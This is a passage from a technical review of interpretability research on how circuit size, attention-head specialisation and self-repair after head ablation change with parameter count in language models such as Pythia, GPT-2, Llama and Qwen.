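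The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 4.6 times as many components, because each neuron in a wider model has more weights. The number of components that account for 90% of the prediction increases only 2.7-fold, so their share of all components falls from 0.051% to 0.030%.

Tracing the inputs back gives a share of 1.7% in the smallest model and 1.4% in the other two. Across all twelve models, the share ranges from 1.1% to 3.4%, with no clear trend. The claim that larger models are more concentrated therefore holds for the components that write the answer directly, but much less clearly for everything those components depend on.

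The smallest sets in the table may understate how many components a prediction needs. Oskin kept a few components at the final position, zeroed the others there and left every earlier position intact, so most of the computation could happen at those earlier positions. The search also succeeded on only about half of the sampled predictions in the Qwen models, and the rest may depend on larger sets.

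The count depends far more on how the contributions are added up than on the exact percentage required. In five models that Oskin trained, lowering the requirement from 90% to 80% reduced the count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99% increased it by about a fifth. But many components push against the predicted token. If the total ignores signs, these opposing contributions also have to be explained, and the count rises from 71 to 55,140 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 191 to 210,394 for Qwen2.5 7B.

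None of these counts measures redundancy, and the 90% set excludes dormant backups. Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components, and used only predictions with a probability of at least 30%. Larger models may still be more confident above that threshold, which would make their circuits look smaller.

### Is the fraction of specialised heads constant?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that the fraction of specialised heads barely changes with parameter count. It was 19.4% in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 18.8% in Pythia-160M and 16.9% in Pythia-410M. The paper calls this an eightfold range of scale, but the largest of these models has only 3.3 times as many parameters as the smallest.

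The method nearly guarantees such a result. It first selects the heads whose outputs vary most with the content of the text, taking 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in Pythia-410M. It then checks which of these attend strongly to a particular kind of position, such as the previous token. The first step selects 20.8% of the heads in each model, so the specialised fraction can't exceed that. The proportion of selected heads that passed the check fell from 93% to 81%.

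The paper supports its claim with a second method, which measures the share of heads that attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token more strongly than chance would explain. This share was 18.1% in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M, but 25.8% in Pythia-1B, so it is not constant even within the Pythia family. It was 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. "Specialised" here refers only to a head's attention pattern, not to the effects of removing it.

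The number of heads in the circuit that copies repeated sequences again follows the model's total number of heads more closely than its parameter count. With the same attention cut-off, the paper found 11 of these heads in Pythia-410M (2.9% of its heads) and 3 in Pythia-1B (2.3%). A looser cut-off raises the number in Pythia-1B to 11.

### Arithmetic circuits at 8 and 70 billion parameters

There is no comparable series of models for arithmetic. The clearest estimates of circuit size come from Llama-3-8B, where Nikankin and colleagues left every MLP layer intact and searched for the fewest attention heads that kept most of the model's performance.

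| Operation | Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 |

Three heads appear in all four circuits: head 2.2, which attends to the operator, and heads 16.21 and 15.13, which carry the operands. The other heads vary by operation, so a circuit covering all four operations would have 22 heads, more than three times as many as the addition circuit. A study that includes more operations will therefore find a larger arithmetic circuit, even in the same model.

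For A + B + C, Mamidanna and colleagues removed heads only from layers 15 and 16, so the five heads that remained in those layers are not a complete circuit. Two of the five, 15.13 and 16.21, are also in the addition circuit of Nikankin and colleagues. The other four heads in that circuit are all in earlier layers.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested Llama3-70B by removing the neurons whose rules match a given problem. As in the 8B model, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules, so the two models seem to use the same kind of mechanism.

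This test doesn't show whether the circuit grows with parameter count, because the researchers removed the same maximum share of neurons from both models. They removed up to about 0.56% of each layer, which is 80 neurons in the 8B model and 160 in the 70B model, whose layers are twice as wide. To compare circuit sizes, they would need to find the smallest number of neurons that reaches the same faithfulness in each model, on problems that both models solve.

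Comparing estimates from different studies can't show how circuit size changes with parameter count, because the estimates depend too much on the rule used to select neurons. In Llama 3 8B alone, the share of neurons that Baeumel and colleagues assigned to their digit circuits for addition was about 40 times the share that Nikankin and colleagues kept. A difference that large between two methods could hide almost any effect of scale.

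### Successor heads from 31 million to 12 billion parameters

Successor heads provide better evidence that one numerical component recurs across sizes. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 12 into 13. They passed each token $t$ through the start of the model, the head and the output matrix:

$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t).$$

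Here $W_E$ converts the token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to a vector it attends to, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. The head passes the test on a token if the next item in the sequence gets a higher logit than any other item. To count as a successor head, it must pass on more than half of a set of numbers, number words, days, months and letters.

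Such heads appeared in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models. Gould and colleagues compared the models by each one's highest-scoring head, so their results show that these heads exist in models of many sizes, but not whether larger models have more of them.

The researchers worked out the mechanism mainly in head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, and report similar representations in other models. The head relies on ten features, one for each remainder after division by 10. The feature for 2 is active for 2, 32 and 172, as well as for "February" and "second". When the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head produced "eighth". Among the numbers from 20 to 29, such swaps worked in 89% of cases where the new digit was larger than the old one. They often failed when it was smaller, because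 the head also has a general bias towards later items.

The successor head studied by Gould and colleagues does several jobs, not only counting. Of the cases in ordinary text where it helped predict the correct token more than any other head did, about 43% involved the next item in a sequence, 24% involved acronyms and 19% involved an item beyond the next one. Larger models might divide these jobs among more heads. Measuring the same percentages for the best successor head at each Pythia size would give some indication, and removing the heads would show whether the jobs had separated.

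### What the extra components might be doing

When a circuit has more components in a larger model, the extra components could be redundant, they could divide the work more finely, or they may not matter and the search included them anyway. In the following toy example, head $a$ was already in the circuit and head $b$ is the addition. Each entry is the drop in the logit difference for the tens digit or the units digit of a sum.

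| Role of head b | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can replace a | 0 | 0 | tens 1 |
| Shares a's job | tens 0.5 | tens 0.5 | tens 1 |
| Has a different job | tens 1 | units 1 | tens 1, units 1 |
| Has no role | tens 1 | 0 | tens 1 |

All four cases give a two-head circuit if the search keeps both heads, but only the first has a positive interaction. Measuring the damage to each digit separately identifies the case in which the heads perform different functions. An irrelevant head has no effect whether or not the other head is present.

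Bayat Makou and colleagues used a greedy search, which keeps only one of two interchangeable connections, so this kind of redundancy would add little to their counts. Growth in a circuit found this way is therefore more likely to come from components sharing a task, components performing new tasks, or loose selection criteria.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a small joint test in a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word. Removing four heads individually lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points. The 32.6-point difference suggests redundancy, but it is measured in accuracy rather than logits.

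Circuit size can also vary without any change in scale. The same model's developer trained it six times with different random seeds, and the method selected between four and six heads for the task. A difference of two heads between a small model and a large one would therefore be weak evidence of an effect of scale if each had been trained only once.

The year task in Pythia would suit a fuller test. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and MLP layers, so a difference in circuit size couldn't come from one model having more components. An experimenter could find a circuit in each model using the same faithfulness threshold, measured in logits, and remove its components separately and in groups. If the damage from removing components together exceeds the sum of their separate effects by more in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M, the Pythia-1.4B circuit is more redundant,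 regardless of which circuit is larger.

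## How compensation changes with parameter count

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) finds support for the common intuition that larger models, which have more attention heads, also have more backup. It studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and its method switched off 31% of the heads in the smallest image model and 40% in the largest. But those heads made the model's image representation worse, and an improvement after removing them doesn't show that other heads replaced them.

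A better test is to damage models of different sizes equally and compare how much of the damage each one compensates for. Gupta and colleagues did this for name retrieval in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six had trained on the same text in the same order, and all preferred the right name on at least 99% of prompts. Their average logit differences were also similar, between 3.95 and 5.05.

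### Accounting for the damage

Gupta and colleagues disabled some of the heads that retrieve the name and split the effect into four terms:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- $D$ is the direct contribution that the disabled heads lose. If nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall by exactly this amount.
- $R$ is the release of suppression. Copy-suppression heads push against the right name, and $R$ is how much less they push after the damage.
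- $B$ is the change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, including any retrieval heads still in place. It is a net figure, so components that start to hurt the answer cancel out components that help it more.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.
- $H$ is the fall in the logit difference that remains at the output.

The two sides are always equal, apart from tiny numerical errors, because $N$ includes whatever the component contributions don't account for. The total repair is $R + B + N$. In one experiment on Pythia-12B, disabling the heads removed 0.85 logits. Release restored 0.08, other components 0.14 and normalisation 0.05, so the logit difference fell by 0.58.

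The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another, so Gupta and colleagues removed more and more heads from each model and interpolated to the point where $D$ was 0.5 logits.

At that point, the rest of Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the 0.5 the heads had lost, so the model favoured the right name by 0.05 logits more than before. The larger Pythia-12B compensated less on this task, restoring only about 0.12 of the 0.5 logits and leaving a loss of about 0.38.

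In the best-known example of self-repair, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three primary heads in GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Such strong repair may be partly a feature of small models, since GPT-2 small has fewer parameters than any of these six Pythia models.

### Two causes that act at different sizes

One cause is that the larger model has less suppression to release. In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the intact model's answer, a quarter of its logit difference. In Pythia-12B, they subtract about 0.2 logits, or 5% of the logit difference. Release alone therefore leaves 27% of the 0.5-logit loss unrepaired in Pythia-410M and nearly 90% in Pythia-12B.

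The other cause is that the remaining heads respond more weakly. Gupta and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment on 2,000 new prompts, with a loss of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits and splits $B$ into heads and MLP layers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | D | R | B, heads | B, MLPs | N | H | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
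| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The other heads offset about 80% of the loss that remains after release in Pythia-410M, but only 9% in Pythia-12B. The amounts they offset are much closer in logits (0.17 in Pythia-410M and 0.07 in Pythia-12B), because release leaves less loss in the smaller model. Total repair is 0.59 logits greater in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-12B, and release accounts for 0.51 logits of that difference.

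Release can't explain the results in between. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B repair the whole loss with practically no release, and nearly all of their repair comes from other heads. Between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the heads' response falls from 0.75 to 0.09 logits while release rises slightly. Total repair therefore drops abruptly, from all of the loss in the three smaller models to between a third and a half of it in the three larger ones.

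### Why larger models might suppress less

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot. When they applied the logit lens after every layer of the intact models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value and then fell back in the four smaller models, but was highest at the output in the two largest. If small models rely on suppression to correct an overshoot, they have more suppression to reduce when the retrieval heads fail.

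The evidence for this is only correlational. In four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but nobody has intervened on either. The overshoot also depends on the choice of rival answer. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, rather than with the repeated name, the score peaked at the final layer in every model.

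The method of selecting suppressing heads could also exaggerate the decline. The scaling comparison uses two copy-suppression heads in every model, although Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads in total and Pythia-12B has 1,440. If larger models divide suppression among more heads, two heads will account for less of it, and the release from the other suppressing heads will be counted in $B$. This would change the split between the two causes but not the total repair.

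Low suppression is probably not a general property of larger models either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* examined four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main signal could reach, 52 pushed against that signal, and their opposition weakened roughly in proportion when the experimenters reduced the signal. Models of this size can therefore have plenty of opposition to release, at least on that task.

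### Helpful responses hidden in the total

A small net response could mean that few heads respond, or that many respond and partly cancel each other out. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues chose the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive attention response. They then disabled the retrieval heads again while holding the chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model. The last two columns are in logits.

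| Model | Heads in the model | Heads chosen | Net response of heads | Extra fall when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 128 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 19 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 1,440 | 34 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Pythia-12B has 34 heads that make up most of the positive response, compared with one in Pythia-1B. Freezing those 34 heads increased the harm by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all its heads was only 0.07. The larger model therefore still has backups that protect the answer. Other heads may cancel much of their effect, for example by taking away 0.23 logits while the backups add 0.30. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested it. Even without cancellation, the increase in harm wouldn't have to equal the net response, because freezing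 heads also changes what later layers receive.

The extra harm from freezing shows no clear trend with model size and is largest in Pythia-2.8B. The number of chosen heads rises with size, but mostly because larger models have more heads in total. The chosen heads make up 2.3% of all heads in Pythia-410M and 2.4% in Pythia-12B.

In Pythia-1B, a single head supplies over 90% of a large response, yet freezing it adds only 0.10 logits of harm. Freezing the suppressing heads as well adds another 0.94 logits. The suppressing heads must therefore suppress less when the backup head can't respond. Normally, the backup head probably restores the signal that they respond to, so they keep suppressing. The near-zero release in Pythia-1B doesn't mean that it had no suppression to release, and the two forms of repair can substitute for each other in this model.

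### Quantised heads and a second model family

Gupta and colleagues also damaged retrieval heads by quantising them, or storing their weights at low precision. At 4 bits per weight, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output ($H/D$) rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though not at every increase in size. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

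Quantisation damaged the models less equally than ablation did. The researchers aimed for a loss of 0.5 logits, but no setting they tried in Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-2.8B reached it, so they used the most damaging settings, with 40 and 170 quantised heads. Compensation also depends on the type of damage. Pythia-410M repaired the whole loss after ablation but only 45% of the loss after quantisation.

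The ablation comparison was repeated in four OPT models. When ablation caused a loss of 0.5 logits, release offset less of that loss in larger models, and in the largest model the suppressing heads suppressed slightly more than they had before ablation. This supports the first of the two causes in a second model family but doesn't test the second cause.

When the experimenters removed half of a model's heads, the trend depended on which heads they removed. If the removed half included many of the top ten retrieval heads, repair declined with model size but stayed positive. For more typical selections, repair varied around zero with no trend.

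*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) quantised the weights throughout several models and found that larger ones amplify the resulting errors less from layer to layer. A large model could therefore suffer less damage initially and still repair less of a given loss, so the results above don't mean that larger models tolerate quantisation worse in general. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that quantisation errors rise sharply as the learning rate falls late in training, regardless of how much data a model has seen. When models with different training schedules are compared, this could be mistaken for an effect of size.

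### Signs that larger models spread the work

Other studies seem to support the original expectation, because removing a few heads often does less damage in a larger model. *Start Making Sense(s)* tested how well a model's internal representations predict human ratings of how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Disabling heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning did about 30 times as much damage in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M.

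The study suggests that heads in the larger model, Pythia-410M, may overlap in function. But Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads as the smaller model, so if all heads contributed equally, each would matter a sixteenth as much even without redundancy. This dilution could account for a good part of the difference between the models. The study doesn't report removing the heads in Pythia-410M both separately and together, so its results don't distinguish dilution from heads backing each other up.

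*The Communication Map of a Transformer* comes closer to such a test. It gave models a sequence of random tokens twice and measured how much better they predicted the second copy than the first. It then separately mean-ablated the five heads most involved in copying, the rest of a larger group of heads with closely linked weights, and the whole group. The table shows the percentage of the copying advantage lost in each removal. The third column covers only those of the five heads that belong to the group, and the interactions are calculated from the last three removals.

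| Model | All five heads | Those in the group | Rest of the group | Whole group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 |

The five heads matter far less in the larger GPT-2 models, and the interaction changes from negative to positive, as one would expect if the larger models had gained backups. But only GPT-2 small and medium give a useful comparison, because in the last three rows removing the rest of the group already destroys nearly all the advantage, which makes a large positive interaction almost impossible. Even for small and medium, the measure is a difference in loss, so effects that simply add could produce the positive interaction.

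Pythia doesn't follow the GPT-2 pattern. Removing five of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads still cuts the advantage by 41%. If larger models rely less on their main copying heads, how much less depends heavily on the model family.

The third study, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and had to label a new sentence. Attention heads called readers find earlier sentences of the same kind and copy their label. Removing the most important reader reduced the correct label's lead in log probability by 22% in the smallest model, 18% in each of the middle two and 15% in the largest.

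Gao and Gao attribute the need for many readers to a limit on each head's output. If no head can add more than $\beta$ to the answer, a lead of $M$ that comes directly from heads requires at least $M/\beta$ of them. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats (units of log probability), so a lead of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. If the lead grows faster with size than the output of a single head, larger models need more heads. This argument does not involve backup, because the heads' contributions add together.

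The reader heads in Qwen3-4B also don't seem to be interchangeable. After removing 17 of the 20 readers, Gao and Gao multiplied the output of the other three by four. This recovered about half of the loss with one kind of label and an eighth with another. They conclude that the removed heads carried information that the remaining three lacked.

Suppression follows a different pattern in Qwen3 than in Pythia. When heads that push against the correct label were removed one at a time, the label's lead rose by a total of 0.8 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model, 3.8 in the 4B model and 3.3 in the largest. Each model had between 13 and 56 such heads. The study didn't measure whether these heads push less when readers fail, but its results are another reason to doubt that suppression always shrinks with model size.

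### How wider spreading and weaker repair fit together

Removing one head can reduce a larger model's output less than a smaller model's, even if the larger model compensates for a smaller share of any loss. Suppose two models each get 4 logits from their retrieval heads. The small one has four heads that contribute 1 logit each, and it compensates for 80% of any loss. The large one has 40 heads that contribute 0.1 logits each, and it compensates for 20%. Removing one head then causes a net loss of 0.2 logits in the small model and 0.08 logits in the large one.

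| Removed | Fall in the small model | Fall in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Heads worth 1 logit | 0.20 (one head) | 0.80 (ten heads) |

The large model looks more robust when one head is removed from each model, but it repairs less when the removed contributions are equal. The studies of word meanings and copying removed a few heads from each model, much as in the first row, while Gupta and colleagues matched the contributions removed, as in the second row.

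Pythia shows some of this spreading. By Gupta and colleagues' criterion, Pythia-410M has 98 retrieval heads and Pythia-12B has 389, roughly a quarter of all heads in each model. Larger Pythia models also have more backup heads that respond to damage, but they show less net repair.

### What the name-retrieval results leave open

Gupta and colleagues drew all their prompts from 30 templates for one task and tested one trained model of each size, so their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. If size had no effect, the three smallest of the six models would still be the three best at repair one time in 20. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models or to this task. However, they didn't compare sizes at equal damage.

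The differences in repair may not be due to parameter count. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and repair almost the same share of the loss, while Pythia-1B has the fewest heads and repairs the most. Among the six models, those with more heads always repair less, but repair doesn't consistently rise or fall with parameter count. The models were also all trained on the same amount of text, so Pythia-410M had about 29 times as much text per parameter as Pythia-12B.

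There is no equivalent measurement for arithmetic, and the method would have to change to make one. $D$ measures only what a head adds directly to the answer's logits. The heads that carry operands in Llama-3-8B act mainly through later MLP layers, so $D$ could be close to zero for a head whose removal destroys most of the model's accuracy. An experimenter could instead remove late neurons that raise the answer's logit, choosing enough of them in each model that their direct contributions add up to the same amount. Pythia would be a poor choice for this, since even Pythia-6.9B got only 58% of two-number sums right in tests by Mamidanna and colleagues.
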